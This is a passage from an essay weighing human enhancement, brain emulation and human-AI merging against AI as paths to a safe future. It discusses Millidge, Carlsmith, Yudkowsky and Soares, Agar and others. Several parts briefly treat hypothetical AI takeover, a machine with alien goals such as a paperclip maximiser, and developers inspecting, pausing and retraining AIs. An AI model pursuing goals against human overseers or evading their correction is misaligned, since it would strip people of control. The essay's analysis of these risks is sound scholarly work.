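Harris also thought that better reasoning makes people behave better. He doubted that racial prejudice is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders, and thought it usually depends on false beliefs that education can correct. He credited education, knowledge, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past century, and saw no need for drugs. But public disapproval and legislation can restrain people who haven't changed their minds. The decline he described is therefore good evidence that societies can improve conduct, but weaker evidence that greater intelligence would improve it.

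Persson and Savulescu were concerned that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Harris himself had said that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. They also suspected that tolerance often conceals a xenophobia that returns when resources run short, citing the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. A more intelligent person with the same prejudice might only find better excuses for it.

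Harris had two further objections. He argued that catastrophes can come from incompetence as well as malice, and that making people kinder does not make them more competent. He also argued that delaying cognitive enhancement does harm, because people die every day from diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never proposed to halt cognitive enhancement, which might be necessary for discovering how to improve character. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese objected that if opposition to cognitive enhancement slows science, it also threatens the development of moral enhancement.

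It may not be possible to improve intelligence and character separately. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (Carter and Gordon, 2014) argues that anyone who aims to make a person think better must also aim at certain moral goods, because thinking well partly depends on them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) also raises the objection that if humans are as bad as Persson and Savulescu think, bad people will design the programme for improving them.

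### Ten million geniuses a year

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks augmented humans would be harder to align than AI. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge considers a plan to breed people intelligent enough to work out how to make AI safe. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm in the laboratory, create huge numbers of embryos, select or edit those with the best genes for intelligence, and bring them to term in artificial wombs. In theory this might produce IQs in the 300s, though Millidge warns that such extrapolations are doubtful.

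He guesses that each child would cost roughly $100,000. A trillion dollars a year, which he thinks is about what the world spends on data centres, would pay for ten million of these children annually, roughly as many as are born in China. He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the children about another 20 to grow up, so the plan would need at least 40 to 50 years to succeed.

Society would then depend on decisions made by people far more intelligent than everyone else, and Millidge thinks we already know enough about humans to be worried. They have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status. Intelligent sociopaths can scheme and carry out elaborate betrayals. Power and wealth tend to corrupt people over time, a claim psychologists have tested in experiments on power. He says that with humans "we already know we are in the worst case world", because humans already have these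 failings, while we only fear that future AI will have them.

Humans are also much harder to inspect and correct than AIs. Developers know how they trained an AI and can choose what it learns from. They can often read its reasoning without the AI detecting it, whereas a person notices when someone puts her in a brain scanner. If an AI turns out badly, they can pause it, restore an earlier version and train it again, or try to edit the fault. They can also copy an AI that turns out well, but every augmented child would be different, so her makers would have to succeed again with each one.

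Millidge argues that breeding for good character as well as intelligence would not help much. Geneticists would have to know which genes produce good character in people unlike any who have ever lived, and each experiment would take about 20 years. He asks what anyone would do if 10% of a generation turned out to be sociopaths with IQs of 300 who were plotting to take over. Executing them, imprisoning them for life and brainwashing them are all horrible options. He concludes that if we can't align machines that we can stop, copy and edit, we have no hope of aligning humans.

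This argument is persuasive about correction but much less informative about how often correction would be necessary. Most teenagers turn out all right, even though nobody can restore them from a backup. The argument also applies mainly to biological augmentation. The owner of a brain emulation could restore it from a saved state, as with an AI, but might still not understand how it worked.

Millidge's critics think that augmented humans would start with better values than an AI. The main reply, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, argues that beings with a similar structure have similar values, and that humans raised in human societies have fairly good ones. It concludes that slightly modified humans in slightly modified societies should too. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the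 dangers of superhuman AI, also says there is no major "human alignment" problem, because augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else.

Vinge would accept that description of their brains, and it is what worried him. The disagreement is about whether ordinary human values are good enough for a being with extraordinary abilities. It also matters whether small changes to a brain cause only small changes in values. Dopamine drugs make some people with Parkinson's disease gamble compulsively, which suggests that small changes to a brain sometimes cause large changes in values.

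The reply also lists practical advantages. Augmented humans would come from many families, schools and countries, so no single company would control them. They would need air and food, which would give them a reason not to ruin the environment. They would also remain expensive to produce, so ordinary people could keep their jobs for a long time, and change would be slow enough for governments to react at each stage. The reply adds that if augmented humans killed all other humans, the result would be very bad but still a human future, which might not reassure the people at risk.

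One commenter thought that if 1% of augmented humans were psychopaths, the other 99% could deal with them, but that 10% was a bit high. At Millidge's rate of production, 1% would mean 100,000 augmented psychopaths a year and 10% would mean a million. They would be heavily outnumbered in either case, but psychopaths are also a minority among ordinary people, and a few of them have still prospered. The commenter also said he would feel quite happy to hand over the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself, each with different genetic edits so that they wouldn't all go wrong in the same way, though others, such as Gannis, would presumably prefer clones of themselves.

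### Adult strength without adult self-control

An augmented being could be dangerous without being wicked. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who supports human intelligence amplification, lists reasons why it might increase the risk from AI. One example is a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless she also gained an adult's self-control, which would limit the harm.

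Benson-Tilsen calls this argument "More capable but not wiser". Intelligence amplification would probably target IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure. If wisdom does not rise with it, people will get better at inventing dangerous technology without getting better at deciding whether to invent it. Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe many of the objections on his list as stated, though some give him real pause. He wants to know both whether to pursue intelligence amplification and how to do it well.

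A commenter on his essay supported the worry by pointing out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Intelligence may therefore not do much to improve judgement about what matters. This evidence is suggestive at best, because many of those people may have considered the risk and disagreed about it, and others may have had no opportunity to help.

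The example also assumes that the child's self-control is far below what her strength requires. An augmented adult would keep the self-control she already had, which is enough to stop most people from using a car as a weapon. It might not be enough for someone who could do as much damage in a moment of temper as an army can in a year. Nobody has ever needed that much self-control, so there was no selection pressure for it.

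Benson-Tilsen also considers who would choose augmentation. If most people regarded it as reckless or wrong, the first to adopt it might be unusually overconfident or selfish, and parents who used it for their children might want to recruit the children to a cause. Augmented beings could then have worse motives than the average person, even if evolution did not cause the difference.

### Sympathy is inherited too

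Evolution also gave humans sympathy, a sense of fairness and a conscience, which Vinge's phrase about fang and talon leaves out. Harris thought it had given us "a vigorous sense of justice". Persson and Savulescu agree that altruism and fairness have a biological basis, so they hope that drugs or genetic changes could strengthen them. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds that certain stages of human evolution made people kinder to unrelated strangers. Even Vinge, when he described the best future he could imagine, hoped that humans would become their own successors and that memory of their roots would temper any injustice.

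Persson and Savulescu answer that this sense of justice mostly covers members of one's own group. It then matters whether augmented beings would regard ordinary people as part of their group. A woman with a memory implant and an unaugmented husband probably would. An emulation with a million copies of herself might not, because the copies would form a closer group than any tribe in history. Shulman thought that copies might die for one another, and evolved loyalty could make them just as willing to kill for one another.

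The history of violence also shows that inherited motives do not fully determine how people behave. Persson and Savulescu quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people if they had been as deadly, in proportion to population, as those of a typical tribal society. The actual toll was about 100 million. Human genes can't have changed enough to explain a twentyfold difference, so something else must have restrained the same motives. Persson and Savulescu reply that weapons have since become more powerful and that one outbreak of violence might now be enough to end all life. If the chance of harm fell twentyfold but the possible harm grew a thousandfold, people would not be safer.

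Humans inherited sympathy as well as savagery, which weakens Vinge's preference for machines more than his fear of augmented humans. Even a mostly decent augmented person could do enormous harm if her decency failed once. But a machine built from scratch would have neither trait, unless its makers found a way to give it sympathy.

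## The view that human values are the safeguard and losing them is the danger

Some people hope to reduce the danger from AI by having augmented humans take its place, or at least arrive before it. They start from the same fact as Vinge, that an augmented human would keep much of the character evolution gave us, and they find it reassuring. Salamon pointed out that values vary starkly even across the animal kingdom, and she thought the range of possible minds was much wider still. To design a powerful AI that wanted to leave human life intact would be like threading a needle. Nobody would have to thread it for a copy of a human brain, because emulations, in her words, "have our values". (She admitted that this has its downsides, and her slide showed marching soldiers.)

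Yudkowsky gives a more sweeping reason, which Joe Carlsmith (2024) quotes and then questions in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky thinks value is "fragile", meaning that the loss of just one of the several things people care about could make the whole future worthless. If the rulers of the future could not feel boredom, for example, they might repeat a single perfect experience for ever. A machine built from scratch could easily lack one of these concerns by accident, whereas a human already has them.

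People who hold this view expect retained human values to keep *p* low in the calculation *p* × *H*, and they fear anything that would remove those values. They have proposed making people more intelligent, merging people with AI through implants, and emulating a brain before anyone builds a powerful AI.

### Emulating a brain first

Salamon thought the present situation must eventually give way to extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, with or without human control. She thought emulation would be only an intermediate stage, but would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

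One reason is that emulations would be more or less like humans, so people could prepare laws and safeguards before the technology arrived. Emulations might also be more cautious, because they could live indefinitely with the results of the risks they took and would already have seen one technological upheaval.

Salamon's most ingenious reason was that emulations would speed up along with their computers. Better computers let less clever people do more dangerous things. Yudkowsky jokes about this as "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. But if chips became ten times faster, the emulated researchers watching an experimental AI would think ten times faster, just as the AI would run ten times faster, so by their own clocks they would have as long as before to notice that something was wrong.

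She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast chips, brain imaging and enough neuroscience to interpret the images, and progress in any of these also helps people build brain-like AI. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop where Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, discussed this problem with Anders Sandberg. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because emulation depends more on knowing how individual neurons behave than how a brain produces thought.

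Others at the workshop doubted that emulation would help. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that study catastrophic risks, said that emulating people to keep up with AI was like helping horses compete with cars. Koene himself worried that the first emulation might be a lone bad actor who became something like a god. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, called a brain a terrible starting point for a self-improving AI, though anyone who fears rapid self-improvement might see that as an advantage.

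Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, while AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work. Emulation could now come first, as planned, only if AI development stopped for a long time.

### Making people more intelligent

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments should first shut down the development of more powerful AI, and that augmented researchers should then spend years or decades working out how to align it. They do not expect these researchers to win a race against AI companies.

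Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they had learned to make gold or only felt that they had. Chemistry survived such mistakes because no single alchemist's error could kill everyone. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising and would expect an idea to work only when it would. They believe such foresight is rare but possible, since Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellite clocks could show its effects.

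Yudkowsky and Soares would trust augmented humans because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic sympathies at every level of intelligence. But they say the candidates should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Even then, they think it is entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

Visible altruism is the least helpful of these conditions, because anyone who wanted to seize power would give to charity publicly. Slowness is more useful, because others could see how each increase affected a person before allowing the next. The plan's modest aim also helps. Its researchers would only have to become clever enough to design a safe AI, which doesn't require minds millions of times larger, and the less they change, the more plausible it is that their values would survive.

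In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues more broadly that intelligence amplification would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. His basic intuition is that more capable people get more of what they value, for themselves, their families and their society. He admits exceptions, such as people who sell cigarettes. He also expects a richer and more inventive society to have less reason to gamble on AI, since millions of geniuses could already be curing cancer.

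He supports this with the reversal test, a method for detecting status quo bias. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible, then making people more intelligent would probably help. Benson-Tilsen says this isn't really a proof, and its first step looks doubtful for AI, because humans who weren't quite intelligent enough to invent the transistor would not need to worry about AI.

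His argument about difficulty is better. Like Persson and Savulescu, he believes it is easier to harm than to help, but he concludes that extra intelligence should favour the helpers, whose projects need more ideas. Many of these projects also allow only one attempt. Someone who wants to build a safe AI may have to get it right the first time, while someone who only wants a powerful one can fail and try again. As with engineered viruses, the argument is weaker for harms nobody can yet cause, since more intelligence could make those possible too.

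Benson-Tilsen accepts that many augmented people might go to work on AI. He replies that society must be badly organized if it sends its smartest people to build something that could kill everyone, and that fixing this will also take brainpower. He may be right, but the people who could fix the problem would grow up alongside those who could make it worse. He hopes most of them would see the danger early, as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. If they were obviously smarter than today's AI researchers and almost all of them warned against the work, it would also be harder for anyone to continue it with a clear conscience.

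### Merging with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favours a closer union with the machine. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that if two species both want to dominate the planet, only one can succeed, so humans and AI would do better not to remain two species. In a passage that The Nation (2026) quotes, he described the alternative as becoming the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the short program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.)

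Elon Musk has long presented Neuralink partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. Altman now has a rival company, Merge Labs, whose long-term mission, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. Outside these companies, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will find it hard to keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines fuse faster.

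The plan's safety depends on which part of the merged being makes the decisions, and a fast connection does not determine which part that is. If human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits of information a second, a person could give her AI about 288,000 bits of instruction in an eight-hour day, or roughly 36,000 typed characters. The AI might make millions of decisions in that time, and she could choose only among options it had selected and described for her. The tax lawyer would approve her implant's summary of a contract much as her busier clients approve the summaries she writes for them.

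People sometimes control agents who know more than they do. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, and a client can find another lawyer. But an implant that sends signals into the brain might directly change what its user wants, which a manager cannot do to shareholders. Competition would also weaken the user's control, because an AI that did not wait for her approval would act sooner than one that did.

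If the AI has goals of its own, merging it with a person's brain leaves the alignment problem unsolved. If the AI reliably does what she wants, its makers have already solved that problem, and she could instruct it through a keyboard. The implant might still usefully help her understand what the AI was doing, but it would not give the AI her values.

Altman's idea of a merge with AI is also loose. In 2017 he thought it might involve electrodes or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his later claim that "the merge happens slowly". If friendship with a chatbot counts, people can merge with AI without making the AI any more human.

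### How an augmented being could lose its values

All three plans would fail if the humans in them lost their human values, and an emulation might lose its own by editing itself. Salamon noted that emulations could enhance their own minds, but warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

Each edit might seem sensible. Suppose an emulation of the tax lawyer removes her boredom so that she can read contracts for longer, then removes the guilt that distracts her after a hard negotiation. When she next considers removing her sympathy for the other side, she no longer has the guilt that might have made her hesitate. She approves each change with whatever feelings the earlier changes have left her. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), James Hughes, a sociologist who supports enhancement, raised the related question of when a person's choice to modify his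 own brain becomes equivalent to selling himself into slavery.

Competition could eliminate human values even if nobody edited them. Bostrom described two ways this could happen in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one, minds hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do it better, until there may be no conscious person left. In the other, the workers are still conscious but have no time for music, jokes or play. Bostrom suggested that people evolved some of these habits as a way of showing off, because wit and good dancing are hard to fake. Employers who could inspect a mind's software would not need such displays to judge its abilities.

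A small advantage would be enough for emulated workers without these interests to become the majority. Suppose they start as one worker in a thousand and multiply 10% more than the others in each round of copying. After 73 rounds the two kinds would be about equally common, even though none of the original workers had changed her mind about anything. After another 73, the workers without these interests would outnumber the others by about a thousand to one. If each round took three weeks, the first 73 would take a little over four years.

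The weak point is the 10%. Curiosity and friendship may make people better at their jobs, and a worker who cannot enjoy a joke may also miss what a customer means. But at the workshop Wiley summarised, Tallinn also suspected that some highly capable emulations might not be quite human, and that giving up part of their humanity might bring them some other advantage. If so, only a limit on competition would protect the rest. Bostrom thought this might require a single world authority, which would itself need trustworthy values.

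Restarting an emulation from a saved copy would stop her values from drifting, and Salamon suggested that repeated testing and carefully chosen roles could make emulations more predictable. But people often discover that they have done wrong only when they see the results. Suppose the lawyer's employer restarts her every morning and asks her to draft one clause of a plan to evict a whole town. She never sees the full plan or meets the people who lose their homes. Her conscience would be intact, but she would be restarted before she could discover the harm and object.

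Growth alone might have a similar effect. Vinge thought a mind that stayed the same size could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be repeating itself. It would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have for the person it had once been. If it felt little for its past self, it might feel even less for people who had never grown. Hughes asked whether a society should allow some of its members to remove all fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. He thought society would have to limit people's freedom to alter themselves in order to preserve a capacity for solidarity.

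### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would avoid these dangers by accepting some moderate enhancements and rejecting radical ones. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he calls an enhancement moderate if it keeps abilities within or close to what is now possible for humans, and radical if it takes them far beyond that. A drug that let someone run a marathon in fifteen minutes would be radical.

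His earlier book *Humanity's End* bases this on what he calls species-relativism. John Danaher's *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), published on Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the reasoning. People should promote what they value, but members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement may create beings who no longer belong to the human species, and whose lives may therefore have no value from a human point of view, so humans should not pursue it.

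The step from "may" to "should not" depends on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough not to act. Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Neil Manson, objected that this is only a template. Anyone using it must say which outcomes are bad enough, how much evidence is needed and how people should respond. He thought Agar still had to supply these details.

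Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, finds the claim about values more convincing. Bostrom had predicted that posthumans (his and Agar's term for radically enhanced beings) would still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Bronstein doubts this because few humans take the great joy that chimpanzees do in picking lice out of each other's hair.

Danaher also asked why a person couldn't become posthuman gradually, keeping a strong link between each stage and the next. Agar (2014) replied in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that dementia is worth preventing even when it is gradual. He thought it would be unwise, given what he values, for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but he did not claim that either is objectively inferior to humans.

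Agar illustrates the loss with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep their memories but adopt the aliens' values, then try to persuade everyone else to join them. So if an augmented person says she is delighted with her new values, that is little evidence of whether her old self would have wanted them.

In his 2007 reply to Agar, Bostrom argued that human values give people reasons to become posthuman. Most people want to avoid cancer at 70, and presumably would still want to at 170. If medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same, he wrote, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years. He compared the opportunity to become posthuman to an infant's opportunity to grow up. Agar later considered a similar comparison. He thought that children should respect the judgement of their future adult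 selves because most children want to grow up, but that an adult who does not expect to become posthuman need not respect the judgement of an imaginary posthuman self.

Besides what the enhanced person would lose, Agar describes a danger to everyone else. He fears that radical cognitive enhancement would produce "post-persons", whose moral insight would be so great that they would have a higher moral status than ordinary people. If a rescuer can save either a person or a cat from a burning building, most people think she should save the person. By the same logic, if the choice were between a person and a post-person, she should save the post-person. Bronstein adds a more practical example from Agar, in which people with a thousand years of life ahead of them have good reason to test treatments on people with only a few decades left.

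The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* finds all this very speculative. Post-persons might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer that humans have misjudged the moral worth of animals, and might then treat us much better than we treat animals. But this would require them to reject the common human practice of experimenting on animals to benefit beings that humans rank higher. A post-person who experimented on humans for the same reason would have kept a human value, and keeping that value would not make humans safer.

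### Whether one person's values would suit anyone else

Retained human values might also fail to protect other humans for a more general reason. Carlsmith asks which steps of the usual argument that a powerful AI would be dangerous don't apply to a powerful human.

The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they try hard to maximise it. Suppose that *V* is almost the same as what you value, *U*. Among familiar choices, whatever scores well on *V* also scores well on *U*. But an extremely powerful being can search far more possibilities for the one that scores highest on *V*. That option may be so far outside ordinary experience that you can't infer anything about *U* from its high score on *V*. If you would dislike a random arrangement of the universe, you would probably dislike this one too.

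Human moral systems seem to diverge in the same way when taken to extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share stations through the middle of a city and then branch off to opposite ends. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think people should give to charity. But if each pursued one idea to the limit, Alexander suggests, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most things today with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But an all-powerful negative utilitarian might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

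Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a happy life in a simulation cut off from reality. Yudkowsky thinks such values would ruin the future. If these friends still held them after careful thought, they would be as bad, by Yudkowsky's standards, as the hypothetical machine that turns everything into paperclips.

Carlsmith says nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that most people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky himself points out that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, because a mind can predict everything accurately and still want something terrible. Humans also have tangled minds and settle their inner conflicts in different ways. Many human wishes are selfish. Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, so they may disagree even if their brains are as alike as possible.

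Carlsmith's title refers to where this reasoning could lead. Someone who has stopped trusting God, and then AI, with the future might go on to distrust every other human, and finally her own later self, whose values might change after she reads a book or has indigestion. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than a paperclip machine would. But he argues that people who call human value fragile need to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to other humans.

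### Fragile values and safe humans

They can explain it if fragility is about losing a value entirely rather than changing the proportions. As a toy example, suppose you care about happiness, variety and truth, and the future's worth to you is the product of the three amounts. Whoever is in charge has one unit of effort to divide among the three.

| Who decides | Happiness | Variety | Truth | Worth to you |
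|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| You | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.037 |
| Someone who puts happiness first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Someone indifferent to variety | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The person who puts happiness first has clearly different priorities from yours, but her future is still worth about 81% as much to you as your own. The future of the person who is indifferent to variety is worth nothing to you. If humans mostly differ in their priorities, while machines built from scratch would probably lack some human values entirely, then augmented humans can be fairly safe even if human values are fragile.

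Yudkowsky's example of boredom fits this reading. But Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that slight changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would make the value of the result fall rapidly. The table assumes that everyone means the same thing by "happiness". If two people mean slightly different things, and each would count the other's version as worthless, they could ruin each other's futures while agreeing on every word. Carlsmith's friends show that some ordinary people would leave out an ingredient others consider essential.

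Even on the more favourable reading, an emulation who removed her boredom would be making the kind of change that is dangerous according to the theory. People who believe that value is fragile should therefore worry a lot about self-editing and about competition that rewards it. Emulation makes both easier, and because emulations can run fast and be copied, one person's priorities could shape everything. This makes Salamon's plan harder to reconcile with their view than the plan to make a few researchers somewhat more intelligent.

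Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid the contradiction by keeping the enhancement modest. It doesn't matter what a slightly smarter chemist would do with the galaxies if she never gets the chance to rearrange them. But then the safety comes from her limited power as well as her humanity, and it would fail if the researchers used the AI they built to give themselves more power.

The same defence also weakens the case against machines. If people can live with considerable differences in values, they might be able to live with an AI whose values were close to human ones. The danger would then depend on how far the AI's values were from ours, not just on whether it came from a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap would be enormous even for an AI trained to sound like us, so they could accept this argument and still prefer augmented humans.

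Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining that one being will control everything. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because no one has absolute power to act on their own. But he does not think dividing power is enough. If a hundred machines shared the world and each wanted a different kind of office supply, they might make peace and still leave no room for humans.

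A reader of his essay disputed that adding powerful beings with different values always makes people worse off. Population growth also adds people who don't share our values and reduces each person's share of power, yet the reader doubted he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. This is a good argument against fearing all newcomers, but a newborn child is only one person among billions, depends on others for years, and can't make a million copies of herself within a week.

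## The view that unequal power and weak institutions are the danger

A newborn child grows up among people who can stop her if she turns out badly. Teachers, employers, police officers and voters have some power over her, and they can use it without knowing what she values. On this view, that power keeps most people from becoming dangerous, and a person with ordinary motives becomes dangerous when nobody can stop her.

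The tax lawyer has always faced such checks. Her partners can outvote her, her clients can leave, and a court can make her return what she takes. But if she thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else, a hearing three months away gives her the equivalent of 250 years to prepare. The court can no longer keep up with her, even though it works as well as before and she is no more ambitious.

This view multiplies *p* × *H* by a third factor, *u*, the chance that nobody stops the harm in time. The expected harm of 1,000 for a hostile augmented being left out *u*, which is the same as setting it at 1. If other people could stop all but one in a thousand of its attempts, the expected harm would fall to 1 (0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000), the same as for a hostile person with ordinary abilities whom nobody stops. Good institutions could therefore reduce expected harm as much as good values could. But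 augmentation probably raises *u* as well as *H*, especially if only a few people have it.

Institutions may also affect how people act on the motives they inherited. *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* explains that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think humans evolved a moral capacity that extends to outsiders under suitable social, cultural and institutional conditions. They therefore reject the idea that evolution left humans with a fixed and narrow morality. If they are right, how dangerous an augmented person is might depend on the society she lives in.

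### Vinge's remedies

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a ban would not prevent the "sinister elite" his reviewer feared, because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The best he could hope for people who stayed unaltered was "benign treatment". He mentioned a rule he remembered from the mathematician I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends didn't believe in the rule, and he admitted that it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

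By 2005 Vinge had two more practical remedies. Since nobody can ban secret military research on intelligence amplification, he wanted much more public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit while the research was still going on. This was partly for the sake of democracy, and partly because he thought that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one human and that large numbers of thoughtful people could give safe advice as events sped up.

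Public research would let outsiders see what was possible and catch up with a secret programme. But military researchers can read published work while keeping their own results secret, so openness could also help the elite it was meant to restrain.

Both remedies need time. Vinge hoped for a "soft takeoff", in which the change to superhuman intelligence takes years. A "hard takeoff", perhaps at the climax of an arms race, might take less than 100 hours, which is too little time to spread a technology to the public.

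Many people can also have access to a technology without controlling it. In 1993 Vinge proposed software to help teams think together, but warned that in politics it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Similarly, if ten million people had implants from the same company, the power the implants provided might belong more to the company than to them.

### Slaughter in either direction

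The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) preferred a ban. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, they argued that human cloning would lead to attempts to make genetically "better" children, and that success would produce a new species or subspecies. They thought its members would probably regard ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the new group first. For this reason, they called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

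War could start without either side being cruel. As an invented example, suppose a community values peace at 1, being conquered at 0, and a successful first strike at 0.6, because even a war it wins would do it harm. It should keep the peace only while it thinks the chance of being conquered if it doesn't strike is below 40%. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more nervous. Ordinary humans would also have a reason to attack early, since the new species would be weakest while it was small and its first members were still children.

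Some people are already willing to take rights away from altered people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson describes asking his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like in future. Most seemed to want weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges. Saying this in a classroom is far from committing violence, but the students knew Hanson, and nothing in the question said that his character would change.

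Annas and colleagues drafted a treaty that would require governments to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned or inheritably modified embryo. They thought that no scientist or company had the right to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could make such a decision. They dismissed equal access to genetic improvement as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their figures, fewer than one person in ten could get modern medical care.

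The treaty would not cover implants, drugs given to adults, or brain emulation. Even a narrow ban can fail because of its wording. British lawmakers believed that a 1990 act prohibited human cloning, but in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the act's definition of an embryo did not cover cloned ones. Parliament was able to pass a new law just two weeks later because nobody had yet cloned a human. A higher court eventually decided that the old law had covered cloning.

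Annas and colleagues call genocide "predictable", but they base their account of how the two species would behave on a biologist's forecast and a series of novels. Humans have enslaved and slaughtered one another without a second species, and that history is better evidence. It makes the fear more credible, but it also suggests that banning new species would leave most of the danger in place.

### Equal rights above a threshold

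The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that augmentation would destroy the reason for treating people as equals. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he argued that equal rights depend on the belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Extending those rights to the women and black people whom the American Declaration of Independence left out took a long struggle. If some people now alter that essence and become superior, he asked, what rights will they claim, and what rights will everyone else have? He thought the threat would be worse for poor countries, which probably could not afford the technology. *All Too Human*, the In These Times review of his book on biotechnology, describes the result as an elite that writes its privileges into its genes and comes to think of itself as a natural aristocracy.

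In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan argues that full moral status belongs to anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer for their own conduct. This is a threshold, so it does not matter how far above it someone is. A 40-year-old gets one vote, the same as a 20-year-old, despite having been an adult for longer. Likewise, a person who thinks faster than a colleague has the same right to life as that colleague.

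Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replied that there may be another, higher threshold for moral status. A school might use one test to sort students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences within the intermediate class don't matter, but a large enough improvement moves a student up. All living humans might likewise have the same moral status only because they differ so little. Agar also cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that even the right not to be killed has degrees. If it is permissible to sacrifice one innocent person to save some very large number, it might still be wrong to sacrifice a being with higher moral status to save the same number of humans.

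Buchanan's strongest objection to this is that nobody can say what the higher threshold would be. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the higher kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. He suggests we defer to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

But mathematicians gain nothing if Agar believes them, whereas posthumans who said they counted for more than humans would gain a great deal. Agar says that beings of lower status might notice that their own kind suffered more often, without understanding why this was justified, but people living under an ordinary tyranny would notice the same thing. If ordinary humans can't tell justified priority from oppression, it would be rash to give up equal rights because a posthuman says they should.

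Buchanan's threshold is a better basis for equality than Fukuyama's essence, partly because it would clearly include a brain emulation that could answer for its conduct. But the threshold only establishes which rights people have. The women and slaves whom the Declaration left out were all above it in 1776 and still had to wait for someone to enforce their rights.

### Law instead of shared values

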